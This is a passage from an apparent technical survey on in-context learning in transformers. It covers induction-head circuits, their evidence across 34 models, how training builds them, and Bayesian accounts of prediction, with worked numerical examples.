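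The formula holds for weak correlations, in a limit where the prompt length and the input dimension grow together. If the range of the correlations grows with the prompt length, a longer prompt may add hardly any independent information, and the analysis can break down.

Correlations between the query and the examples instead lower the error, because examples that resemble the query are especially informative about its label. In experiments by Letey and colleagues, this helped linear attention only modestly and softmax attention much more. They suggest that softmax attention can put its weight on the most informative examples for a particular query, while linear attention has to use sums over the whole prompt. In ordinary text the next word usually depends heavily on what came just before it, so linear attention may be a worse stand-in for softmax attention on language than the regression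 results with independent examples indicate.

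## Attention-only transformers and induction heads

In ordinary text, a word and the word that follows it occupy separate positions, so a model has to link them. Most of the regression theory leaves out this step. An attention-only transformer with two layers can make this link, and its lack of feedforward layers lets researchers trace how.

### Reading a transformer as a sum of paths

Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, as a list of zeros with a one in that token's place in the vocabulary. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the token into the starting residual stream, and a final matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. For a model with one attention layer, leaving out position information and layer normalisation, the scores at position $i$ are

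$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_U W_O W_V W_E\, t_j ,$$

where each head has its own attention weights and its own $W_O$ and $W_V$. The term on the left is a direct path from the current token to the output. It can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head.

The attention weights still depend nonlinearly on the tokens because of the softmax. Elhage and colleagues address this by imagining two runs of the model, one that records the attention weights and another that holds them fixed. With fixed weights, the scores are a linear function of the tokens and equal the sum of the paths' contributions.

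Each head then splits into two matrices, which have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\underbrace{W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E}_{\text{where to look}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{W_U W_O W_V W_E}_{\text{what to copy}}$$

The where-to-look matrix gives the match score between any current token and any earlier token, up to a constant. The what-to-copy matrix gives how much attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. Every entry has a plain meaning, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read.

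In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning that they raised the score of whatever token they attended to. Heads also store three-token patterns. For example, a head can attend from "in" back to "keep" and promote "mind", which completes "keep … in mind". If the same head also completes "keep … at bay", it must promote "bay" after "keep … in" as well, because the tokens it promotes when attending to "keep" do not depend on the token it attends from. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained weights, an early case of explaining a language model's mistakes from its parameters.

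A second layer adds paths that run through two heads in a row. If each layer has 12 heads, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, removing all the paths through pairs of heads made little difference to the loss. The first layer mattered mainly because its outputs changed which positions the second-layer heads attended to.

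This method fails when a transformer has feedforward layers. These layers apply a nonlinear function $g$ to the sum of the heads' outputs, and in general $g(u+v) \neq g(u) + g(v)$, so the effect of one head depends on all the others. Feedforward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the method leaves most of a full model unexplained.

### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B … A, the model should predict B next. In the first layer, one head attends from each position to the previous one and copies the previous token's identity into a spare part of the residual stream. The position holding B then also contains the information that A came before it.

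In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the final A from the current token. It computes its keys from what the first-layer head wrote to the residual stream, so the query matches the position whose previous token was A. The head therefore attends to B, and because its values come from the token at the attended position, it raises the score of B.

A single head in the first layer cannot do the same. The pattern continues with B after the prompt A B C D A and with D after C B A D A, but both prompts have B second, D fourth and A last. A first-layer head computes each match score from only the two tokens involved and their positions, so the ratio of its weights on B and D is the same in both prompts. To distinguish the prompts, the score for B has to depend on the token before B, and only an earlier head can supply that information. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2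 of a different circuit that also needs two layers, in which the earlier head finds the *position* of the previous A and the later head attends to the position after it.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a string of random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of English could not help the model. The second-layer heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token due next. A later correction to one of their diagrams showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the trained circuit is somewhat more complex than the minimal one.

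Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how well the idealised description fits trained heads, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their own results. He replaced the trained attention weights of one head at a time with an exact rule and compared the loss with that of a model without the head. Attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, attending to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing for two-token matches added another 10%. These rules therefore leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a two-layer model.

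### Induction heads in 34 language models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They analyzed 34 language models during training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without feedforward layers, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The full-scale models all had feedforward layers and ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

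They identified induction heads by their behavior, counting a head if it found and promoted the right continuation in a repeated sequence of random tokens. They measured in-context learning with the loss score described earlier, which compares the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th.

In every model with more than one layer, the advantage of the 500th token rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a few billion tokens, and stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and 0.4 nats means giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their scores on this measure stayed low.

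As expected, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two things that appear together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key of the position before it:

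$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \lambda\, k_j + (1-\lambda)\, k_{j-1},$$

with a mixing weight $\lambda$ that the head learns in training. This gives a single layer the information about preceding tokens that it otherwise lacks. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The experiment is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is the minimum needed for the jump, though larger models may well use more than the minimum.

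The strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a model and measuring what gets worse. For each head in the small models, Olsson and colleagues recorded all attention weights in a normal run, then ran the model again with those weights fixed and that head's output set to zero. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. This conclusion is fairly secure because the direct path depends only on the current token, so in-context learning has to come from the heads, and their contributions nearly add up. However, the method understates the role of previous-token heads, because fixing the attention weights keeps the induction head attending to the right position even when a previous-token head is removed.

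Ablations mean less in models with feedforward layers. Removing a head can push a feedforward layer's inputs outside their usual range and do damage even if the head played no part in the task. For the full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues did not run complete ablations at all, because the cost rises faster than the size of the model. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with feedforward layers | Large models |
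|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The main alternative explanation considered in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that the jump in in-context learning occurs when a model learns to chain heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change, and the others could matter more in a large model. The paper also uses only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, which makes the match in timing between the jump and the formation of induction heads weaker evidence of a causal link.

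They also described individual heads in large models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended from words in a French or German sentence to the matching words in the English original. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit, and it placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. Unlike the textbook induction head, which matches identical tokens, these heads match on meaning. A few examples cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

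The score itself is also a problem for the broad claim. It settles near 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, before the measurement starts. Because the score hardly differs between these two models, it is little help in explaining why larger models are better few-shot learners.

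### Counting what came next

An induction head that copies a single earlier continuation is a crude predictor when a token has had several different continuations. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. They drew new transition probabilities for every training sequence, uniformly from all the possibilities, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

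With $k$ possible tokens, suppose that token $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before the current position and that $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times. Leaving aside the little that the opening token reveals, the Bayesian prediction after another $i$ is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

Consider the sequence a b a a b a b b a, with two possible tokens. Before the final position, a has occurred four times, followed by b three times and by a once. Different strategies give quite different forecasts:

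| Strategy | Probability that b comes next |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Frequency of b in the sequence | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Frequency of b after a | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Bayesian prediction | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The induction circuit can compute the frequency of b after a. If the second-layer head spreads its attention equally over all positions whose predecessor was a, each of the four positions gets a weight of 1/4, and the weighted average of their tokens is 3/4 b and 1/4 a. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head and give weights that implement it in a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. Trained two-layer models developed the same attention patterns and came close to the Bayes-optimal loss, but one-layer models did not.

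*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that their experiments assume unlimited training data and do not examine what happens when the prior over chains changes.

### Blending long and short matches

Simple counting works poorly when the next token depends on several previous ones. A context of two or three tokens may have occurred only once before or never, and raw frequencies give zero probability to any token that has not yet followed it. Before neural networks, builders of language models handled this by smoothing, which meant mixing the estimate from a long context with estimates from shorter ones, or adding small imaginary counts to every possible continuation.

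D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that induction heads can do both. Earlier analyses had assumed attention so sharp that only exact matches receive any weight. With finite attention weights, partial matches count as well. In their construction, the first layer has one head for each of the last $k$ tokens, and the second-layer head gives position $s$ a weight proportional to

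$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{matches}} \beta_r\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the places $r$ at which the context before $s$ agrees with the current context. The prediction is the weighted average of the tokens at these positions.

In the sequence above, only one preceding token matters. A position whose predecessor was a then has weight $w = e^{\beta}$, and any other position has weight 1. There are four positions of each kind, not counting the opening token, which has no predecessor. Three of the matching ones hold b, as does one of the others, so

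$$p(\text{b}) = \frac{3w + 1}{4w + 4}.$$

A very large $w$ gives 0.75, the plain count. With $w = 5$ the result is 16/24, or 0.67. This is a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the frequency of b after a (0.75) and one third on its overall frequency (0.50). Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method, also mixes estimates from contexts of different lengths, but it fixes the weights in advance. In the attention head, the weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains. When the full context has never occurred, its weight falls to zero and the weight shifts to shorter contexts. The head also uses matches with gaps, where an older token agrees and a more recent one does not.

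Setting $w = 5$ reproduces the Bayesian prediction for this sequence, but other counts would need a different $w$. The head can reproduce the prediction for any counts if every sequence begins with a special start token whose value adds equally to all possible continuations. If the start token gets twice the weight of an exact match and partial matches get almost none, the prediction for b becomes (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), which is the Bayesian formula.

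The best kind of smoothing depends on the data. When each context has its own unrelated transition probabilities, D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained models without a start token blended partial matches and approached the Bayes-optimal predictor. Models with a start token used it to add imaginary counts. When contexts ending in the same token tended to continue alike, as they often do in language, the models blended partial matches even with a start token and clearly beat every fixed additive correction. They also gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token than on the older one, which suits this kind of data. D'Angelo and colleagues did not prove that the learned weights are optimal. A standard two-layer transformer with a feedforward layer showed the same attention patterns.

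These results show that the same two layers can copy a phrase word for word or perform inference, estimating probabilities with something like a prior, depending on how sharply they match earlier tokens and how much they attend to the start token.

### How training builds the circuit

It is hard to explain how training produces the induction circuit, because its two heads depend on each other. The previous-token head is useless until a later head reads its output, and the later head has little to match on until the previous-token head works. Since gradient descent changes weights in small steps, each head must lower the loss somewhat before the other is fully formed.

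In the Markov experiments, models first predicted uniformly, then used the overall frequencies of tokens in the sequence, and moved to pair frequencies only after a long plateau. Edelman and colleagues explain this order with a simplified linear model. In this model, the first training step pushes the second layer towards matching each token with itself, while the signal for the first layer mostly favors the current position over the previous one. When the first layer attends to the current position and the second layer has barely changed, the model computes exactly the overall frequencies. The first layer learns to attend to the previous position only once the second layer has begun to match tokens. Overall frequencies also seem to slow learning, since models trained on chains in which those frequencies carry no information learned faster, even when tested on the original chains.

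Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the timing for a model with two layers and one head in each. A prompt contains $N$ pairs of an item and its label, followed by one of the items, and the model must return that item's label. If all weights start at zero, every training step uses the full data distribution and the data look the same in all directions, then training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. Three of these directions make up the induction head:

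- **Look-back weight:** in the first layer, each label attends to the item before it.
- **Match weight:** in the second layer, the query attends to the label whose item equals the query.
- **Output weight:** the final matrix passes the retrieved label on as the prediction.

The three weights grow in reverse order of their place in the network. At the start, both attention layers average over everything, and the average contains the right label at a strength of about $1/N$, so the output weight can start growing immediately. The match weight grows next. Even an untrained first layer gives each item slightly more weight at its own label than at any later position, because the average there runs over fewer tokens. This signal is very weak, and the gradient on the match weight is of order $1/N^2$. Once queries attend to roughly the right label, the look-back weight receives a strong signal and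 grows quickly.

Total training time is therefore proportional to $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the items and labels are all orthogonal to one another and that the query always repeats the last item. Simulations by Muşat and colleagues matched the predicted rate. When they trained only the three weights, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so changes in the other 16 directions are not needed for it to form.

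In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) isolate the first layer and ask why its attention pattern appears so suddenly. They train a single layer to output the previous token at every position and calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data. Their theory is Bayesian in a different sense from the one used so far, because it assigns probabilities to a network's weights rather than to the tasks in a prompt. The calculation reduces to comparing two patterns, equal attention to all positions and attention to the previous position only.

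With softmax attention, the uniform and copying patterns can each be a local optimum. As the amount of data grows, the copying pattern improves relative to the uniform one, and at around 300 training sequences it becomes the better optimum. The loss then drops abruptly, as in a phase transition. With linear attention, the layer passes smoothly through a stage of equal attention, and its attention then sharpens gradually. Networks trained in the ordinary way matched the theory in both cases. The theory of linear attention, though useful for regression, would therefore not capture the abrupt transition seen with softmax.

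These accounts offer two possible reasons for abrupt learning. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the first layer cannot learn until it gets a signal from the layers above it. Lavie and colleagues train that layer directly on the correct answers and still find a jump, which the softmax causes. But their jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, not over the course of one training run, and a language model's first layer is never trained this way. Both effects may occur in real models, but neither theory covers natural text.

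### Copying on the regression prompt

Suppose a network receives the small regression prompt used earlier as a sequence of separate numbers: input 1, output 1.0, input 2, output 1.6, input 1. An exact-matching induction head finds the earlier input 1 and copies the number that followed it, 1.0. The Bayesian answer is 0.80 because, unlike copying, it accounts for the noise in the first output, the prior and the second example.

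Softer matching makes this prediction worse. With a weight of 5 on the matching example and 1 on the other, the average is (5 × 1.0 + 1.6)/6, or 1.1, and no weighted average of 1.0 and 1.6 can fall below 1.0. A start token with a value of zero can lower the prediction. If the start token has a quarter of the weight of an exact match, and the second example has none, the head predicts 1.0/1.25 = 0.80. Ridge regression gives the same prediction from the first example alone, because the noise variance is 0.25. The second example happens to lie on the line through the origin with slope 0.80, so including it doesn't change the ridge prediction.

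The predictions no longer agree when the query is 3. Exact matching has nothing to copy, and a soft average of the outputs stays between 1.0 and 1.6 at best, whereas ridge regression predicts 2.4. A head that only retrieves or averages outputs cannot continue a trend. The single softmax head in the regression theory could fit a line because training also gave it an output scale suited to its random inputs. Literal copying is even less useful on the 20-dimensional problem that the transformer of Garg and colleagues solved, because a query there almost never repeats an earlier input.

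In language tasks, too, copying can account for only some answers, such as names, repeated phrases and labels that have already appeared in the prompt. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", an induction head that matches on the arrow promotes "house" and "cat". These words indicate that the answer should be an English noun, but the head can't copy the correct answer, "dog", because it isn't in the prompt. Tasks like this are a large part of why researchers have looked for other mechanisms in language models, such as heads that produce function vectors, which are internal summaries of the task in the prompt.

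## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Theories of single heads and attention-only transformers explain what a network computes by analyzing its weights. The Bayesian approach instead uses the training data to determine which predictions would be best, regardless of the network that makes them. Under certain premises, a sufficiently well-trained model must approach those predictions, and most of the dispute is about how far those premises hold.

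### Why training favors Bayesian predictions

The argument has three premises:

1. The training data arise in two stages. A hidden task comes from a prior, and the examples or text then come from that task.
2. On such data, the posterior predictive has the lowest possible expected loss.
3. Training brings the model close to the lowest possible loss.

It follows that the model predicts almost as if it had inferred the task from the prompt, although the training objective never mentions tasks.

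The second premise is a theorem with a short proof. Let $c$ be everything in the prompt, including the query. Let $p(y \mid c)$ be the true probability that $y$ comes next under the two-stage process, and $q(y \mid c)$ the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss on this prompt is

$$-\sum_y p \log q \;=\; -\sum_y p \log p \;+\; \sum_y p \log \frac{p}{q}.$$

The model has no influence on the first term on the right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. Since $\log z \le z - 1$,

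$$-\sum_y p \log \frac{p}{q} \;=\; \sum_y p \log \frac{q}{p} \;\le\; \sum_y p \left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0,$$

so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The best possible model therefore outputs $p(y \mid c)$. By the law of total probability, this is the average of the tasks' own predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which is the posterior predictive.

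Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a version of this proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and point out that it applies to every architecture. Because the proof doesn't depend on the architecture, it cannot show that a particular network can represent the posterior predictive, or that training will find it. For example, a single linear-attention head cannot compute ridge regression, so training only brings it to the closest approximation it can compute.

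The proof also shows that a model's training loss exceeds the minimum by its KL divergence from the posterior predictive, averaged over training prompts. If this excess is 0.01 nats, the probabilities that the model and the posterior predictive assign to any event differ by at most about 0.07 on average. However, a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 training prompts could have a divergence of 100 nats and still add only 0.01 nats to the average. The argument is therefore strong for prompts that resemble the training data but weak for prompts that are rare in it.

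### Two priors, one prompt

The small regression prompt shows how the prior affects the answer. It contains the pairs (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.6), the query is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. With the prior $w \sim N(0,1)$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{w^2}{2} - \frac{(1.0 - w)^2 + (1.6 - 2w)^2}{2 \times 0.25}\Big).$$

This is a normal distribution with variance $1/(1 + 5/0.25) = 1/21$ and mean $4.2/(5 + 0.25) = 0.80$. The mean is the ridge regression estimate. The Bayesian forecast for the query also includes a variance, which is $1/21 + 0.25$, or about 0.30.

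Now suppose only two slopes are possible, 0.5 and 1.5, each with prior probability one half. The squared errors on the examples add up to 0.61 for the first slope and 2.21 for the second. The examples therefore favor the first slope by a factor of $e^{(2.21 - 0.61)/0.5} = e^{3.2}$, or about 24.5, and its posterior probability is 0.96. The prediction is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1.5, or 0.54.

Both answers follow from Bayes' rule, though the examples alone suggest a slope near 0.8. If more examples with a true slope of 0.8 arrived, the second predictor's posterior would concentrate on 0.5, the closer of the two slopes its prior allows. A model trained on only a few tasks has a similarly restricted prior, but whether transformers actually follow it is an empirical question.

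### Identifying a concept from an unnatural prompt

Few-shot prompts are unusual text, so the optimality argument alone doesn't explain why language models handle them. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues studied when inference still works on such prompts.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" represents pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model produces a sequence by moving at random between hidden states, each of which emits a token. Each document has a concept $\theta$, drawn from a prior, which sets the probabilities of moving between states. In the paper's example, the concept is the pattern of a Wikipedia biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the later sentences of a document well, a model has to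 infer which concept the document follows.

A prompt might list "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on separate lines. Each line fits the biography concept, but the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" does not, because a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation. The prompt as a whole is therefore improbable even under the correct concept, and standard theorems about posterior convergence don't cover this case.

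Let $\theta^*$ be the correct concept and $\theta$ a wrong one. After $n$ examples, the posterior odds of $\theta$ against $\theta^*$ are the prior odds multiplied by

$$\exp\big(n\, r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac1n \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}.$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, these odds fall exponentially. The tokens inside each example favor $\theta^*$ on average, while the unnatural jumps between examples may favor $\theta$, but only by a bounded amount. For examples of $k$ tokens, Xie and colleagues require that

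$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\Vert\, \theta) \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}} .$$

The left side is the evidence that the tokens of one example provide for the correct concept. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{start}}$ bounds the effect of starting each example in an unlikely state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$ bounds the effect of the separator (such as a line break), which may be more typical of a wrong concept. If the inequality holds for every wrong concept, the model's most probable answer converges to the correct one as $n$ grows.

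Suppose each example supplies 3 nats of evidence and the jumps can remove at most 2. The correct concept then gains at least 1 nat per example on average, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000 over ten examples. If the jumps could remove up to 4 nats, the theorem would guarantee nothing, but the correct concept might still become the most probable because the actual loss could be smaller.

The theorem also assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, that $\theta^*$ is one of the pretraining concepts, and that every transition between hidden states is possible under $\theta^*$. Without this last assumption, a single transition between examples could permanently rule out the correct concept.

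When concepts form a continuum, some are too similar for the inequality to hold. Xie and colleagues proved that, in that case and under further conditions, the remaining excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. Longer examples help because their inputs also provide evidence about the concept. Stanford AI Lab uses this to explain why prompts with randomised outputs can still be useful, since the randomisation removes only one of several sources of evidence.

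To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens from five concepts and trained small transformers and LSTMs on them. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. Accuracy stayed flat when the training data had only one concept, and in-context learning also failed when the data contained every possible token transition but no concepts. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as expected of a predictor whose prior covers only the five training concepts.

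Other results are harder to explain. With 64 examples of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy and an LSTM reached 96%, although their losses on held-out pretraining text were almost the same (1.33 and 1.35). This can happen because few-shot prompts are rare in the pretraining distribution, so the loss barely constrains predictions on them. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some sensitivity to order is compatible with exact inference, because order matters in a hidden Markov model, but it is hard to say how much without the exact posterior for these prompts.

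### The price of not knowing the task

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, describe the ideal language model as performing Bayesian model averaging, the standard statistical name for calculating the posterior predictive. They measure its success by regret, the extra loss compared with a forecaster who knew the task from the start.

The regret has a simple bound. The Bayesian predictor gives the observed outputs a total probability that is a sum over tasks, and the true task contributes one of the terms:

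$$p(\text{outputs}) \;\ge\; p(\text{true task})\; p(\text{outputs} \mid \text{true task}).$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the total extra loss is at most $\log (1/p(\text{true task}))$, however long the prompt. The average extra loss over $t$ examples is therefore at most this bound divided by $t$.

In the film-review example, swapped labels had a prior probability of 0.2, so the total extra loss cannot exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats. If three glowing reviews in a row are labelled "bad", the Bayesian predictor's total loss is 1.92 nats, while a forecaster who knew about the swap would lose 0.32. The difference of 1.60 is just under the limit. For a task with a prior probability of one in a million, the extra loss would be at most 13.8 nats, so even a very unlikely task adds little to the average loss per example in a long prompt, provided the prior includes it.

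Zhang and colleagues also construct a variant of attention that performs the Bayesian averaging for a linear model with Gaussian coefficients and noise. The theorem of Mahankali and colleagues implies that standard linear attention cannot perform this averaging exactly.

### Distance from the Bayes predictor

Squared error allows a cleaner separation between the model's shortcomings and the uncertainty that no model could avoid. Let $f(x)$ be the correct noiseless answer, $M$ the model's prediction and $B$ the posterior mean. For a given prompt,

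$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - M)^2\big] \;=\; (M - B)^2 \;+\; \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big),$$

where the average and the variance are over the posterior. The cross term vanishes because $f(x) - B$ averages to zero. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, average this identity over prompts and call the two parts the Bayes Gap and the Posterior Variance. Better training or a better architecture can reduce only the Bayes Gap, and the Posterior Variance falls only when the prompt contains more information.

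On the small regression prompt, the Posterior Variance is 1/21, or 0.048. The linear head predicts 0.99 instead of 0.80, which adds a gap of 0.035. Averaged over all prompts with two examples, the head's error is 0.53, of which ridge regression shares 0.23 and the remaining 0.30 is the Bayes Gap. The formula that Mahankali and colleagues used to find the best head is another instance of this identity.

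The identity holds for any model, but the main theorem bounds the Bayes Gap only for transformers with *uniform attention*. In these, the query and key matrices are zero, so every example gets the same weight. A feedforward network turns each example into $m$ features, the attention layer averages them, and a second feedforward network combines the average with the query. If the model trains on $N$ prompts with $p$ examples of $d$-dimensional inputs, the Bayes Gap is at most of order

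$$m^{-2\alpha/(d+1)} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac1N,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the Bayes predictor varies with the prompt. More features allow a closer approximation but need more training data.

Equal weights are reasonable when the examples are independent, because the Bayes predictor then ignores their order. But the feedforward networks in this model perform nearly all the computation, which makes it almost the opposite of an attention-only transformer. The bound therefore doesn't help explain trained attention patterns such as induction heads.

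Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression problems. Its measured Bayes Gap depended jointly on $p$ and $N$, much as the theorem suggests. A fitted formula with both quantities explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less.

Another theorem covers mixtures of task families. Under certain conditions, the error from not knowing the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, while the error from not knowing the particular function within the family falls more slowly. The trained transformer behaved this way, and after a few examples it came close to a predictor that knew the family in advance. In Mao and colleagues' terms, short prompts would then mostly test skill recognition and longer ones skill learning, although a single Bayesian calculation covers both.

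### Checking small transformers against exact posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues tested the argument on problems whose posteriors they could calculate exactly. At every position, they compared the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of the model's forecast with that of the correct forecast.

In one problem, each sequence presents a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols, one pair at a time. After $k$ pairs, the next output is equally likely to be any of the $20 - k$ unused symbols, so the correct entropy is $\log_2 (20 - k)$ bits. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such mappings, too many to memorise. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits. A feedforward network of the same size, which received the whole context as one long input, had an error of 1.85 bits.

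Another problem used hidden Markov models with five states. Each sequence opened with a description of its hidden Markov model, so the network had to infer the current hidden state but not the model's parameters. The transformer's error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps, while the feedforward network's was about 0.4 bits at both lengths.

Two forecasts can have the same entropy and still differ, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured KL divergences. The transformer's divergence was about 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the mapping problem and 0.0001 nats for the hidden Markov models. It was larger, at 0.034 nats, on linear regression with three inputs and six examples, the problem closest to single-head theory. The feedforward network's divergence on that problem was 0.22 nats.

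A comparison of architectures included LSTMs and Mamba, a newer design that also passes information forward step by step. The comparison added a recall task, in which the network sees pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one of them.

| Network | Error on one-to-one mappings (bits) | Error on hidden Markov models (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
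| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance level |

The transformer's error on hidden Markov models is about 650 times larger here than in the main experiment, even though both models have about 2.7 million parameters. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the main experiment's lower error to a model optimised for the task. Its near-perfect result is therefore better evidence of what a small transformer can learn than of what it usually learns.

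Attention is not necessary for Bayesian prediction, since Mamba did better than the transformer on the hidden Markov models. The LSTM failed, even though LSTMs beat transformers in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, which also used hidden Markov models. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues used the same five hidden Markov models throughout, so a network could store them in its weights, whereas Agarwal and colleagues generated a new one for every sequence.

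### Choosing between kinds of task

The kind of task was fixed in these experiments, but Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made it uncertain as well in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. In one experiment, half the sequences followed a rotation, $x \mapsto x + c$ modulo 16, and half followed an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the 16 numbers.

The first pair does not distinguish the two, because every output is equally likely under both. Once the first pair fixes $c$, a rotation predicts the second output with certainty, while an arbitrary mapping gives it a probability of 1/15. If the second pair fits, the posterior probability of a rotation rises from 0.5 to 15/16, or 0.94, and a third fitting pair raises it to 0.995. Under Bayes' rule, the simpler explanation becomes more probable here because the rotations spread their probability over fewer functions.

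A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the correct entropy, and one with 25 million came within 0.008. But the error rose to 1.28 bits when the numbers were replaced with arbitrary symbols that were reassigned in every sequence. The prompt began with a header giving the order of the symbols, so an exact Bayesian predictor would have done as well as before. Increasing the model to 316 million parameters reduced the error only to 1.17 bits. When the arbitrary symbols kept the same meaning throughout training, the error was 0.009 bits.

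Changing the symbols did not increase the error when the task needed no arithmetic. For mappings that return the original input when applied twice, $f(f(x)) = x$, the error was 0.009 bits, perhaps because the network only has to find an earlier output that matches the current input and retrieve the input paired with it. The network failed on maps of the form $x \mapsto ax + b$ modulo 17 even with ordinary numbers, with an error of about 1.1 bits at both 2.8 and 25 million parameters. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning on rotations, so better training might still succeed on these maps.

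The posterior predictive minimises the loss in all of these problems, but training reached it in some and stalled far from it in others. The optimality argument therefore identifies the target, but whether a network reaches it depends on the computation that the target requires.

### Can any predictor be called Bayesian?

A sceptic may object that the Bayesian account cannot be falsified, because any model that predicts one token at a time, even an untrained network, can be described as Bayesian. Multiplying such a model's predictions gives a probability for every possible sequence, and each prediction is an exact conditional probability under that distribution. The entire sequence can then be treated as the hidden "task", so that inference just means discarding sequences that contradict the prompt.

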